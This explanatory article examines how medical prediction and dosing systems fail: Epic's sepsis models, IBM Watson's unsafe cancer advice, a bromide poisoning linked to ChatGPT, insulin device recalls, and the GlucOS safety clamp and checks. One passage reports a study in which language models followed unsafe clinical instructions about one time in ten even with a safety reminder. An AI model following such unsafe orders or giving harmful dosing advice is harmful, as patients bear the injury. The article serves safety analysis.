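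The company's figures differ from the independent ones partly because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and the score rises fifteen minutes later. A careless evaluation would count that correct score in the model's favor, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes this problem in a test on 77,000 hospitalized adults. The model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.

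The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several diseases, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good warning could help the most people at these hospitals.

### What the newer sepsis model changed

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust with their own patient records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions in 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems. The table gives the range across the four systems. For the second row, the researchers set each model's alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

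| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking of patients (AUROC) | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new model was better at every site. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. But the score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss many more patients.

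The 60 percent figure is also too high, because the study left out patients whose sepsis appeared in their first hour, who made up 10 to 30 percent of all cases. It excluded them because the company recommends ignoring scores from that hour if no blood count is available, as they vary too much. At the Michigan site, where the excluded share was 30 percent, the model caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, or about 42 percent of the total.

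The study's definition of suspected infection may also have biased its results. It counted an infection as suspected when the patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert more likely to count as correct.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 89 percent of the time under the definition on which it was trained, and 85 and 94 percent of the time under two other common definitions. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, and clinicians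 would have had to check nearly nine patients for each case found. When the analysis included only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, the 89 percent figure fell to 75 percent. Some of the new version's apparent accuracy may therefore still come from what doctors have already noticed.

A model's accuracy can also be much lower per prediction than per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the second version of a sepsis model had an AUROC of 86 percent when each hospital stay counted once, but only 62 percent when each score counted separately. Counted by score, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse can ignore a false alert, or check the patient once and silence the next few. A program that started a vasopressor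 by itself would act on single scores, so the per-score results are the relevant ones for automated dosing.

A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found that several of Epic's prediction tools did worse in independent tests than in the company's own reports. Epic disputes how much the older studies apply to its current products, and a spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies in the review tested first-generation models. That is a fair objection to the review, but by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 used the second.

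All of these studies measured accuracy, not injuries. A missed patient is worse off only if the staff would have acted sooner with a warning, or if they took the low score as reassurance. Delay can matter in sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality. But multiplying that figure by the number of patients the model missed would not give a death toll, because clinicians recognize many of these patients without the model.

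### A cancer drug for a bleeding patient

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended whole treatments, which an oncologist could accept or reject. The main evidence against it comes from presentations that Andrew Norden, an IBM Watson Health executive, gave inside the company in June and July 2017. According to the slides, as reported in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018), customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples" of unsafe advice.

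In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy together with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label includes a warning of severe or fatal hemorrhage and an instruction not to give the drug to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer center that helped train the program, said it believed the case was part of system testing and did not involve a real patient. The slides that STAT saw contained no mention of harm to any patient.

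By 2017, Watson was learning mostly from hypothetical patients, whereas the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective had learned a false pattern from real outcomes. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and one or two doctors per cancer type supplied the treatment recommendations. Invented cases avoid confounding by treatment, but they contain no outcomes, so the program could learn only what those doctors would prescribe. It also had few examples of unusual combinations such as lung cancer with severe bleeding.

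Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the use of invented cases, arguing that they can reflect the newest treatments, while real records show how doctors treated patients years ago. This is reasonable in a field that changes as fast as cancer care. But IBM executives had publicly said that Watson used data from real patients, and doctors who believed this may have trusted Watson more than they should have.

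IBM's published studies mostly measured how often Watson's recommendations matched those of oncologists. In his slides, Norden described these studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Agreement is also a poor measure of safety. If Watson matched the doctors in 95 of 100 cases and recommended a potentially fatal drug in one of the other five, its score would still be 95 percent.

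IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation" of the product. It told STAT that it had released 11 software updates in the previous year and added national treatment guidelines. By then, 230 hospitals used the program. The documents show that IBM knew about dangerous recommendations, but they don't show how common these were or include a case in which a doctor followed one.

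### Bromide instead of table salt

The case with the clearest injury involved ChatGPT rather than a medical device. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk reported it in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide. He bought it online and used it for three months "after consultation with ChatGPT", according to the report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

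A man came to an emergency room saying that his neighbor was poisoning him. He saw and heard things that weren't there and tried to escape. Doctors diagnosed bromism, a form of poisoning that was once common because sedatives contained bromide. He spent three weeks in the hospital.

BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. That makes the man's account plausible, but the wording of his question is unknown, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. Some newspapers left out this uncertainty. Palat's *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips* states as fact that the AI recommended sodium bromide, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says that headlines sensationalized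 a more cautious report.

Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been correct, though dangerous as dietary advice. If the man had said he wanted to eat it, the answer didn't fit his question and contradicted basic toxicology. If he had only asked about replacing chloride, the main failure was the lack of a follow-up question about his purpose. In either case he chose the amount himself, so this isn't an example of a machine setting a dose.

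OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, referred Live Science to its terms of service, which say the product is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The terms assign responsibility, but they don't ensure that a knowledgeable person checks an answer before a patient acts on it.

In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) treat false content, belief in it, changed behavior and injury as separate outcomes, because evidence for one doesn't establish the next. They found very little evidence connecting AI misinformation to clinical harm. The bromide case is unusual because the behavior and the injury are both well documented, though the evidence for the false content itself is weaker.

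### How often language models get doses wrong

The bromide case can't show how often chatbots give dangerous advice, and research on AI in pharmacy helps less than its volume suggests. Of the papers Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 68 percent had no more than two sentences on risks to patients, and only 7 percent made risk a main subject. Most papers that mentioned hallucinations did so in passing, without examining what harm could follow. The review's search ended in March 2025, so it missed tests of newer models.

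Some of the striking percentages in circulation don't measure errors in ordinary use. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which five language models gave false health information in 88 of 100 answers. The researchers had instructed the models to mislead, so the figure measures how easily someone can misuse them, not the error rate for a patient who asks an honest question about a drug.

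A single error rate would also be inadequate for doses because it doesn't separate small errors from dangerous ones. Suppose two models each get 2 percent of insulin doses wrong, and the example patient needs 3 units. One model's typical mistake is 3.2 units, which would lower glucose by an extra 8 mg/dL. The other model misplaces the decimal point and writes 30, an error far more likely to kill someone. A useful test therefore has to report the size and direction of each error, along with the model version and whether the question included everything needed to work out the dose.

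ECRI (2026), a US patient safety organization, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among the year's ten most significant health technology hazards. It reported that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. In one of its tests, a chatbot approved placing an electrode for electrical surgery over a patient's shoulder blade, which could cause burns. ECRI bases the ranking on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of devices. The ranking is an expert judgment about which hazards deserve attention, so first place doesn't mean that chatbots hurt more people than the other nine hazards.

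### Insulin devices that did cause injuries

Insulin devices set doses using numbers they generate, and their manufacturers have reported many injuries. Three US recalls show that different parts of a system can cause the same kind of harm.

| Fault | What went wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor: Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus, 2025 | Some sensors reported glucose that was too low | Too little insulin, or too much sugar |
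| Software: Tandem's t:connect app for iPhones, 2024 | The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery | Insulin stops when the pump shuts down |
| Input screen: Insulet's Omnipod 5 app for Android, 2023 | The bolus calculator ignored a decimal point typed as the first character | ".5" units becomes 5 |

The sensor problem was the most serious. In November 2025, Abbott announced that about 3 million sensors in the United States came from the affected production line. It had received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the problem. None of the deaths occurred in the United States. The reports don't prove that the sensors were responsible, since people with diabetes also become seriously ill for other reasons.

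A falsely low glucose reading can harm people who dose insulin by hand, because they skip insulin or eat unnecessary sugar. Some automated insulin pumps also use glucose sensors, and their controllers withhold basal insulin when the reading is falsely low.

Tandem had reported 224 injuries and no deaths by April 2024. The dose calculation was sound, but the pump could stop delivering insulin with little warning. In the Omnipod case, the calculator used a number the user hadn't meant to enter. Someone who read the confirmation screen carefully could have caught the error, but a person who approves several boluses a day may not look closely each time.

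These faults show how much damage a wrong number can cause once it enters an insulin system, although none of them was a misprediction by a learned model. They are the most realistic guide to what a hallucinated forecast could do, because the pump responds to a number the same way whatever its source.

People who use a recalled device may not hear about the recall. ECRI ranked failures to communicate recalls of home diabetes technology fourth on its 2026 list of health technology hazards. Hospitals have staff who track equipment, but a person at home may have moved, changed phones or bought the sensor from a pharmacy that keeps no customer contact details for the manufacturer to use.

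### Why a fatal prediction could go unrecorded

None of these cases involved a death or serious injury caused by a learned model that set a dose by itself. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, mainly because few people have used one. The University of Virginia's hotel trial and the six-person home trial of AIDANET together covered about 54 patient-days of neural-network dosing, far too few to reveal rare failures.

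The US system for reporting device injuries is not designed to find hallucinated predictions. Manufacturers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have a similar duty, but patients and individual doctors can choose whether to report. Most insulin pumps are used at home, so reports of many injuries depend on someone deciding to contact the company.

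The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. The agency warns that a report doesn't establish what caused an event, and that the reports can't be used to calculate rates, because many events are never reported and the database doesn't include how many people use each device. The reports also don't consistently record whether a device contains a learned model or which software version was running. A search for "neural network" would miss a death caused by a wrong forecast if the person who filed the report wrote only "low blood sugar, patient found unresponsive".

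Harm from chatbots is even less visible. ECRI notes that chatbots aren't regulated as medical devices, so device reporting duties don't apply when a patient injects a dose that a chatbot suggested. In the bromide case, the hospital learned of ChatGPT's involvement because the patient recovered and explained what he had done.

A death from an automated overdose would leave much less evidence. Blood glucose falls after death, so an autopsy can't easily confirm hypoglycemia. The pump's log might show that the controller ordered 3 units of insulin at two in the morning and that the pump delivered them correctly. Since the log doesn't have to include the prediction behind the dose, a false prediction could go unnoticed, and the company could accurately report that it found no malfunction in the pump.

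## Hard limits on the dose

A learned model usually gives no sign that a prediction is false, but ordinary code outside the model can still limit or replace the resulting dose. A rule that does this is an output constraint. It applies only to the dose itself, so it works the same way whether a neural network, a language model or hand-written rules produced that dose.

### Four simple limits

US rules for automated insulin controllers set no maximum dose, so designers have to choose their own limits. The table shows four kinds, with settings invented for the example patient (glucose 120 mg/dL, correction factor 40, basal rate 1 unit an hour).

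| Limit | Setting | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single dose | 2 units | A misplaced decimal point that turns 3 units into 30 | Six doses of 2 units in half an hour |
| Highest delivery rate | 4 units an hour | A command to deliver 12 units in half an hour | A false forecast that lasts an hour and adds 3 units |
| Cap on insulin on board, not counting basal | 3 units | Repeated corrections that add up to 12 units | 3 units when the patient needs none |
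| Suspension at low glucose | Below 70 mg/dL | A model with the wrong sign that orders more insulin as glucose falls | 3 units delivered while glucose was still 120 |

Some limits block overdoses that others allow. Six doses of 2 units would each pass the limit on single doses, but the cap on insulin on board would stop them at 3 units. Even together, the four limits allow the example patient to receive 3 unneeded units within an hour.

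Tighter settings would prevent this but would also block doses that the patient needs. The cap would have to be 1.25 units to rule out hypoglycemia from a starting glucose level of 120 mg/dL, but the patient needs 6 units for a lunch with 60 grams of carbohydrate. A fixed cap must allow the largest dose a patient ever needs, so it is too high for the rest of the day. A system can exempt meal doses that the user confirms and set a low cap for automatic corrections, but this doesn't help if the system is supposed to cover meals that the user doesn't announce.

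A cap on insulin on board also depends on how long the program assumes insulin lasts. Suppose it assumes three hours, but insulin lasts five in this patient. Three hours after a 3-unit dose, the program counts nothing on board and allows another 3 units. By the straight-line rule, 1.2 units of the first dose are still active, so the second dose brings the total to 4.2 units.

GlucOS, the experimental insulin system whose designers warned that an unchecked "hallucination" could be lethal, limits the dose in several simple ways. According to Venugopalan and colleagues, its basal rate can't exceed a maximum in the user's settings and drops to zero if current or predicted glucose is at or below a shut-off level. The system can also give very small automatic boluses, but only if at least 4.2 minutes have passed since the last one, glucose is at least 20 mg/dL above target, and the forecast is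 no more than 2 mg/dL below the current reading.

The example patient is exactly on target at noon, so a false forecast couldn't trigger one of these boluses. It could only change the dose through the slower basal rate.

### How the GlucOS clamp works

A clamp is an output constraint that cuts a requested dose back to the nearest permitted value. The GlucOS clamp recalculates the permitted value every five minutes by running a second, simpler controller beside the learned model. This PID controller uses only glucose readings and the record of delivered insulin. It is "reactive", meaning it adds insulin only after glucose rises, so it can't give insulin for a predicted meal that never comes.

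In each cycle, GlucOS takes these steps:

1. The learned model and the reactive controller receive the same recent history, and each calculates a basal rate for the next 30 minutes.
2. The clamp adds up how much more insulin the learned model has given over the past three hours than the reactive controller would have. This is the learned model's lead.
3. The clamp subtracts the lead from a fixed allowance, which equals three hours of the patient's basal insulin.
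4. If the new request fits within the remaining allowance, the pump receives it unchanged. If it doesn't, the pump receives the reactive controller's dose plus whatever is left of the allowance.

As a formula for the upper limit, with all doses in units over the next 30 minutes, this is

dose = R + min(P − R, 3B − H)

where R is the reactive controller's dose, P is the learned model's dose, B is the hourly basal rate and H is the lead. A lower bound works in the same way and limits how far the learned model can fall behind the reactive controller.

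The learned model runs outside the core program that commands the pump, so users can replace it without changing the safety code. The code that limits the dose is 25 lines long. Venugopalan and colleagues compare this with the main dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, which has 1,192 lines, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branches. The comparison favors GlucOS somewhat, because code that limits a dose can be simpler than code that has to find a good one. But short code is easier to check, and every dose must pass through it before reaching the pump.

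### A 3-unit error with the clamp

The example patient's allowance is 3 × 1, or 3 units. At noon, the false forecast of 240 mg/dL adds 3 units to the model's proposed dose. The reactive controller uses the reading of 120, which is on target, and calculates the normal basal rate. The two doses differ by exactly 3 units, so the clamp allows the whole overdose. If the model had proposed 30 extra units, the clamp would have cut them to 3.

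The clamp therefore doesn't prevent this overdose, and its safety depends on the reactive controller correcting for it afterward. Once the learned model has used up its allowance, the pump follows the reactive controller, which counts the extra insulin on board and withholds basal insulin. The liver keeps releasing glucose, and three hours without basal insulin offset the 3 extra units.

Suppose the false forecast persists until 12:30, by which time the pump has delivered all the extra insulin, and the reactive controller then withholds basal insulin for three hours. By the straight-line rule, the patient's glucose falls to about 68 mg/dL at 3:30, just below the threshold for hypoglycemia. A request for 30 units would have the same result, because the clamp reduces both requests to the same dose.

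The clamp counts only the last three hours, so by half past three the early lead has dropped out of the total, and a model that is still wrong can add another 3 units. By then, however, the reactive controller has withheld about as much. As long as the reactive controller orders no insulin, the learned model can deliver at most 3 units in any three hours, which is the patient's normal basal supply. Even a model that always requests far too much can't raise the long-run total above that level. It can still deliver the insulin in bursts, so the low-glucose shut-off has to block any burst that would come at a dangerous time.

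The allowance represents a similar risk for most patients. By two common clinical rules of thumb, basal insulin makes up about half of a person's daily total, and the correction factor is about 1,800 divided by that total. If a person takes T units a day, three hours of basal insulin would nominally lower glucose by

3 × (T ÷ 48) × (1,800 ÷ T) = 112.5 mg/dL

The T cancels out, so the result is the same for a small child and a large adult. A fall of that size from a glucose of 120 would be fatal if nothing offset it.

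Withholding basal insulin may not be enough in two situations. The first is exercise, which can make the body much more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL instead of 40, the same 3 units have a nominal effect of 240 mg/dL. The second is when basal insulin is already off. Suppose the patient takes 6 units for lunch and then doesn't eat. The reactive controller withholds basal insulin to offset the lunch dose, but the clamp still allows a false forecast to add 3 units. The controller has no more basal insulin to withhold, so someone has to notice and give the patient sugar.

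### Do all correct algorithms give the same total?

Venugopalan and colleagues base the clamp on the premise that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, such as the time it takes to digest a meal and absorb the insulin for it, and differ only in timing. For a 60-gram lunch, a predictive model might start adding insulin at noon, while a reactive controller waits until the readings rise. If both return the example patient to 120 mg/dL by evening, both have given about 6 units for the meal. The predictive model's lead over the reactive controller is then insulin the patient would have needed anyway.

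The total insulin a patient needs is nearly the same under any algorithm, because the same food and the same liver produce the same amount of glucose for insulin to clear. An algorithm that leaves the example patient at 160 mg/dL instead of 120 uses 1 unit less. Above roughly 180 mg/dL, the kidneys pass some glucose into the urine, and that glucose needs no insulin, so a slow controller may need less in total. Overdosing also changes the comparison, because a patient who eats 20 grams of sugar to treat low blood glucose has added food that takes 2 units to clear.

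The length of the period is a more serious problem. Insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully, but the clamp compares the two controllers over only three. After a large lunch that nobody announced, a sound model may be right to give 6 units early. The clamp lets it get only 3 units ahead of the reactive controller, so the rest has to wait until that controller responds to the rising glucose. A longer comparison with a larger allowance would cover the meal better, but it would also allow a larger overdose. The premise justifies giving the model some allowance, but only tests can justify the compromise of three hours.

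Two algorithms can also deliver the same total dose without being equally safe. An algorithm that delivered all 24 units of the example patient's daily basal insulin at midnight would have the right total, but the patient would probably be dead by morning. The cap on the lead excludes such an algorithm.

### Tests on virtual patients

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the clamp on 21 virtual patients in a simulator. They first compared the reactive controller with a neural network that predicts meals, with and without the clamp. The table gives the average time in range. Its last column shows how much of the network's advantage over the reactive controller remained when the clamp was on.

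| Age group | Reactive controller | Network alone | Network with clamp | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88% |
| Adolescents | 81.98% | 85.23% | 82.38% | 12% |
| Children | 77.31% | 86.60% | 85.42% | 87% |

The clamp reduced time in range by 0.6 percentage points for adults, 1.2 for children and 2.9 for adolescents. Venugopalan and colleagues call the overall drop slight, which is true for adults and children, but for adolescents the clamp removed nearly all of the learned model's benefit. Adolescents may have needed more insulin before meals than the clamp allows, but the averages don't show the cause.

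The researchers then multiplied every dose from the network by ten. Without the clamp, average time in range fell from 88.44 percent to zero, and the virtual patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL. With the clamp, they spent 78.22 percent of their time in range. In a separate test, the network gave a tenth of the correct dose. Without the clamp, the three virtual patients in the published example spent most of their time above range. With the clamp, all the virtual patients were in range more than 70 percent of the time.

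This is strong evidence that the clamp makes an otherwise certain catastrophe much milder, but weaker evidence that the result is safe. An average of 78.22 percent in range leaves more than five hours a day out of range, and the paper doesn't report how much of that time was high glucose and how much was low. The split matters because five hours a day below 70 mg/dL would be dangerous, whereas five hours slightly above 180 would be undesirable.

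The reactive controller alone, with no learned model, kept the virtual patients in range 82.48 percent of the time on average. A sound network with the clamp raised this by about 4 points, and a network that overdosed tenfold lowered it by about 4. In this test, a user who adds a learned model therefore risks losing about as much time in range as they could gain. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to fail and how much of the lost time is hypoglycemia.

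The overdoses were also deliberate and extreme. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that subtler attacks are possible and say they concentrated on extreme ones because these do the most harm. That is true without a clamp but may not be with one, because the clamp cuts a tenfold and a hundredfold overdose to the same size, so timing starts to matter more than the size of the original dose. A model that kept its overdoses within the limit and gave them only during exercise or after a skipped lunch could do more harm than one whose doses are always too high.

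A smaller error might never reach the limit. Suppose the model gives the example patient 1 unneeded unit at 2 a.m. every day. Its lead never exceeds 1 unit, so the clamp never activates, and each dose nominally lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL while the patient is asleep. The reactive controller offsets the dose by withholding basal insulin for an hour, which should be enough on an ordinary night. The forecasters that learned false drug effects from patient records make errors more like this than like a constant tenfold overdose, but the tests didn't include them.

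The clamp also depends on the glucose sensor being accurate within its usual margin of error. If the sensor reports 200 when the patient's glucose is 120, the reactive controller and the learned model both calculate 2 unneeded units. The clamp does not reduce the dose, because the learned model's dose is no higher than the reactive controller's.

### One person's experience

Only one person, whom the paper calls Bob, has reported results from using the whole system. He started with the reactive controller on November 23, 2023, and switched fully to the neural network on January 31, 2024. The paper covers the network's first week, through February 6.

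Bob's time in range rose from 96.3 percent with the reactive controller to 97.2 percent with the network, or by about 13 minutes a day. His time below 70 mg/dL fell from 0.67 percent to zero, or by about 10 minutes a day. Changes this small in a single week could easily have come from what he ate or how much he exercised. Bob's glucose control was excellent before the switch, which made him an unusually safe person to test. He and the researchers reviewed his data every week, and he saw his endocrinologist four times a year instead of once.

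The week gives a better idea of how often the clamp intervenes:

- In 33.0 percent of cycles, the network and the reactive controller issued the same command.
- In 39.9 percent, they differed and the pump followed the network.
- In 27.1 percent, they differed and the pump followed the reactive controller.

The safety controller overrode the network about 78 times a day. Venugopalan and colleagues consider this a suitable balance between freedom and protection, and they point out that learned models do make wrong predictions. But the figure doesn't show how many of the overridden requests were wrong. The controller may have been mostly blocking wrong doses or mostly delaying insulin that Bob needed, though his results suggest that any delays did him little harm. Either way, a limit that intervenes this often is part of normal dosing, so the quality of the reactive controller affects the patient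 every day.

By July 2025, Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model similar to the one in OpenAPS. The paper doesn't explain why. The switch shows that a user can change the predictive model and keep the same safety code, as the designers intended. It also means that the published evidence on a neural network in GlucOS comes from one person's use over one week.

### Comparing expected and observed glucose

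The clamp relies on the reactive controller, which depends on the patient's settings. If exercise suddenly makes those settings wrong, both controllers calculate doses that are too high. GlucOS therefore also compares the expected change in glucose with the actual change, a check that Venugopalan and colleagues call the "biological invariant".

Every five minutes, the program looks back over the last 30 minutes. It calculates how much glucose should have changed, given the insulin that became active and the patient's correction factor, and compares this with the sensor readings. The rule is

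expected change − observed change ≤ 30 mg/dL

where a fall counts as a negative change. Suppose the example patient needed 0.5 units of basal insulin in that half hour, but 0.75 units became active. The extra quarter unit should have lowered glucose by 10 mg/dL. If it actually fell by 45, the calculation is −10 − (−45), or 35. This breaks the rule, and the program stops delivering insulin.

The program acts only when glucose ends up lower than expected, since a patient whose glucose is higher may have eaten. If readings return to the expected course within two hours, automatic dosing resumes. If they don't, the program alerts the user and changes to manual dosing, in which the pump supplies only basal insulin until the user decides otherwise. When sensor readings are missing, GlucOS first switches from the learned model to the reactive controller, which can work with estimated readings for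 a short time, and then to manual dosing if the gap continues.

Over 90 days in the summer of 2024, Bob's data broke the rule about 1,600 times, or 9.0 percent of the time. Of these violations, 49 lasted at least 30 minutes, and the longest lasted 65 minutes, so none reached the two-hour limit. The researchers reviewed one week by hand and found that exercise had caused all five violations that week. This is encouraging because exercise is one of the conditions the check should detect. But five cases are few, and nobody could count the dangerous changes that the check missed.

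The definition has also changed between versions of the paper by Venugopalan and colleagues. The 2024 version describes a limit of 30 mg/dL on the difference between calculated and actual glucose in either direction, while the 2025 version compares changes over 30 minutes and acts only when glucose is lower than expected. Both versions report the same figures for the same 90 days, so it is unclear how often the current check would stop insulin. The researchers also didn't test the check on virtual patients, explaining that existing simulators can't imitate a sudden change in a person's physiology.

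A check that compares expected and observed changes in glucose can't detect every sensor fault. A sensor that always reads 80 mg/dL too high still shows changes correctly, so the two would agree even while the patient's glucose fell dangerously low.

### Warning the user in time

Once the pump has delivered too much insulin, the remaining defense is for the patient to eat sugar, so GlucOS tries to warn its user before glucose gets low. It fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extends it 15 minutes ahead. If the example patient's glucose has fallen steadily from 106 to 82 mg/dL over those 20 minutes, it is dropping by 1.2 mg/dL a minute and would reach 64 in another 15 minutes. The phone therefore sounds an alert while the patient is still at 82.

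Six students with type 1 diabetes used only the alerts for two months, along with the standard alarms on their glucose monitors. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent, or from about 39 to 23 minutes a day, and all six improved. There was no comparison group, and people often manage their diabetes more carefully when researchers are watching. It is still plausible that the alerts helped, because an alert at 82 mg/dL gives sugar more time to work than an alarm at 70.

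Experience with the students led to two design changes. The researchers at first chose when the alerts would sound, but later let users set the threshold and how often the alert repeats. Five of the six changed the standard settings. The alerts also originally came from a separate app that needed an internet connection. After one student couldn't receive them on a canoeing trip, the researchers moved the alerts into the core program, although this complicated the program they most wanted to keep simple.

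Alerts do little to help someone who sleeps through them or is already confused. They use the same sensor as the controller, so a false reading can make both fail at once.

### What the mathematical proofs cover

The code for a safety limit can contain errors. Formal verification, which proves that a program has a stated property for every input that meets certain conditions, can find errors that ordinary testing misses. Venugopalan and colleagues applied it to the clamp, the check on glucose changes, and the code that delivers boluses and basal insulin. They proved 31 properties of eight functions, including that the basal rate is never negative and never exceeds the user's maximum.

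The work uncovered nine bugs, none of them in the core algorithms. Seven let the program issue commands with impossible values, including negative doses and insulin deliveries that ended before they began. Another possible failure was a division by zero if a user entered the same start and end time for a basal rate. A human reviewer would probably concentrate on the dosing formula and could overlook a mistake like this on a settings screen.

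The proofs apply to a copy of the app's code. The iPhone app is written in Swift, and no tool translates Swift into Dafny, the language of the proofs. The researchers therefore copied the functions by hand, line by line, and ran the same tests on both versions. If the tests missed a copying mistake, the real app could have a bug that the proofs rule out only in the copy. The proofs also cover only eight functions of the core program, which has about 5,100 lines.

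A proof also depends on its assumptions about the devices. For the check on glucose changes, the researchers assumed that sensor readings are within 10 percent of the true value and that pump doses are within 1 percent. The program has to allow for the worst case within those bounds. If it reads 120 mg/dL twice, half an hour apart, true glucose could have fallen from 132 to 108. That possible fall takes up 24 of the permitted 30 mg/dL, even though the readings haven't changed. At 200, the allowance for sensor error is 40 mg/dL, which is already over the limit. Taken literally, the published formula would therefore stop insulin when glucose is high and steady, unless the program had expected it to fall by at least 10 mg/dL.

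The published equation for the expected change also appears to have the wrong signs. If the pump delivers exactly the basal insulin the example patient needs, the expected change should be zero, but the equation gives a rise of 40 mg/dL in half an hour. The app probably uses a correct version, because otherwise Bob's data would have broken the rule almost constantly. Formal verification can't catch this kind of mistake because it shows only that the code matches its specification. A person still has to check that the specification describes the body correctly.

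A limit also has no effect if the pump doesn't receive the limited dose. The driver, the program that translates commands for the pump, has about 14,500 lines, nearly three times as many as the core program. If a faulty driver sent a 3-unit command twice, the patient would get 6 units even if the clamp had worked correctly. GlucOS therefore compares each message sent to the pump with the command that the core program issued, and switches to manual dosing if they differ. If the driver drops a command to cancel insulin, the core program sends the command itself. The researchers tested this with a deliberately altered driver and a pump attached to a stuffed animal, and the system detected every change. It raised no false alarms in a week of normal use by a person.

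No independent replication of the GlucOS results is publicly known, so all of the evidence comes from the team that built it. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, propose another insulin controller, which enforces safety bounds on glucose without a detailed model of the patient. They describe it as provably safe when the patient's characteristics are uncertain. Their design is an alternative to GlucOS, so it doesn't provide a second test of the clamp.

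### Safety instructions for language models

Developers who use a language model can also write a limit into its instructions, such as "never recommend more than 3 units". The instruction influences the model's output but doesn't constrain it, so the model can still write "30 units". Code that reads the number and rejects anything above 3 enforces the limit whether or not the model follows the instruction.

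A 2026 study led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York measured how much such instructions help. According to Market Business News, they gave 20 language models clinical cases that included an unsafe instruction and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some versions of the cases also included a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety. The reminder reduced harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 percent, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

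These few lines of text removed about two in five of the harmful choices, which is a useful gain, but one choice in ten was still harmful. The researchers also ran the same case ten times, and about 80 percent of these sets gave the same type of answer every time. Some of the other sets mixed safe and harmful answers, so a developer who tried a case once and got a safe answer could be wrong to rely on it.

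Of the study's 601 cases, 501 were variations on 50 invented templates, and the other 100 came from a database of hospital records. Repeating the cases under different conditions produced more than 10 million answers, but that number is a poor measure of how varied the cases were. The multiple-choice questions tested whether a model would follow an unsafe order, not whether it could calculate a dose. The researchers say the results don't estimate the risk in real hospitals, so 10.1 percent isn't the rate at which a reminded chatbot would give a dangerous amount of insulin.

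Enforced limits cover fewer kinds of error than reminders. Code can reject 30 units because a programmer can set the maximum in advance, but it can't easily recognize that a request concerns the wrong patient or that the patient has just mentioned skipping lunch. A reminder may lead a language model to ask about such things. If a developer also caps the dose, the cap blocks any dose above it even when the model doesn't follow the reminder. Smaller doses can still be dangerous. For the example patient at 120 mg/dL, 2 unneeded units would pass a 3-unit cap and could still cause severe hypoglycemia.

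## Checking each dose against a second forecast

A fixed limit that lets the example patient take 6 units for lunch also lets a false forecast add several unneeded units in the afternoon. A predictive gate is a more selective output constraint. It uses a second forecast to predict how the requested dose would affect glucose, and it rejects or reduces the dose if glucose would fall too low. Unlike the GlucOS clamp, which compares two doses, a gate compares a dose's predicted result with a safety limit. Some insulin pumps use a simple form of this gate, suspending insulin when they predict low glucose.

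As a small optimization problem, the gate finds the dose u that minimizes

|u − r|

subject to 0 ≤ u ≤ r, and forecast glucose ≥ floor at every moment up to the horizon

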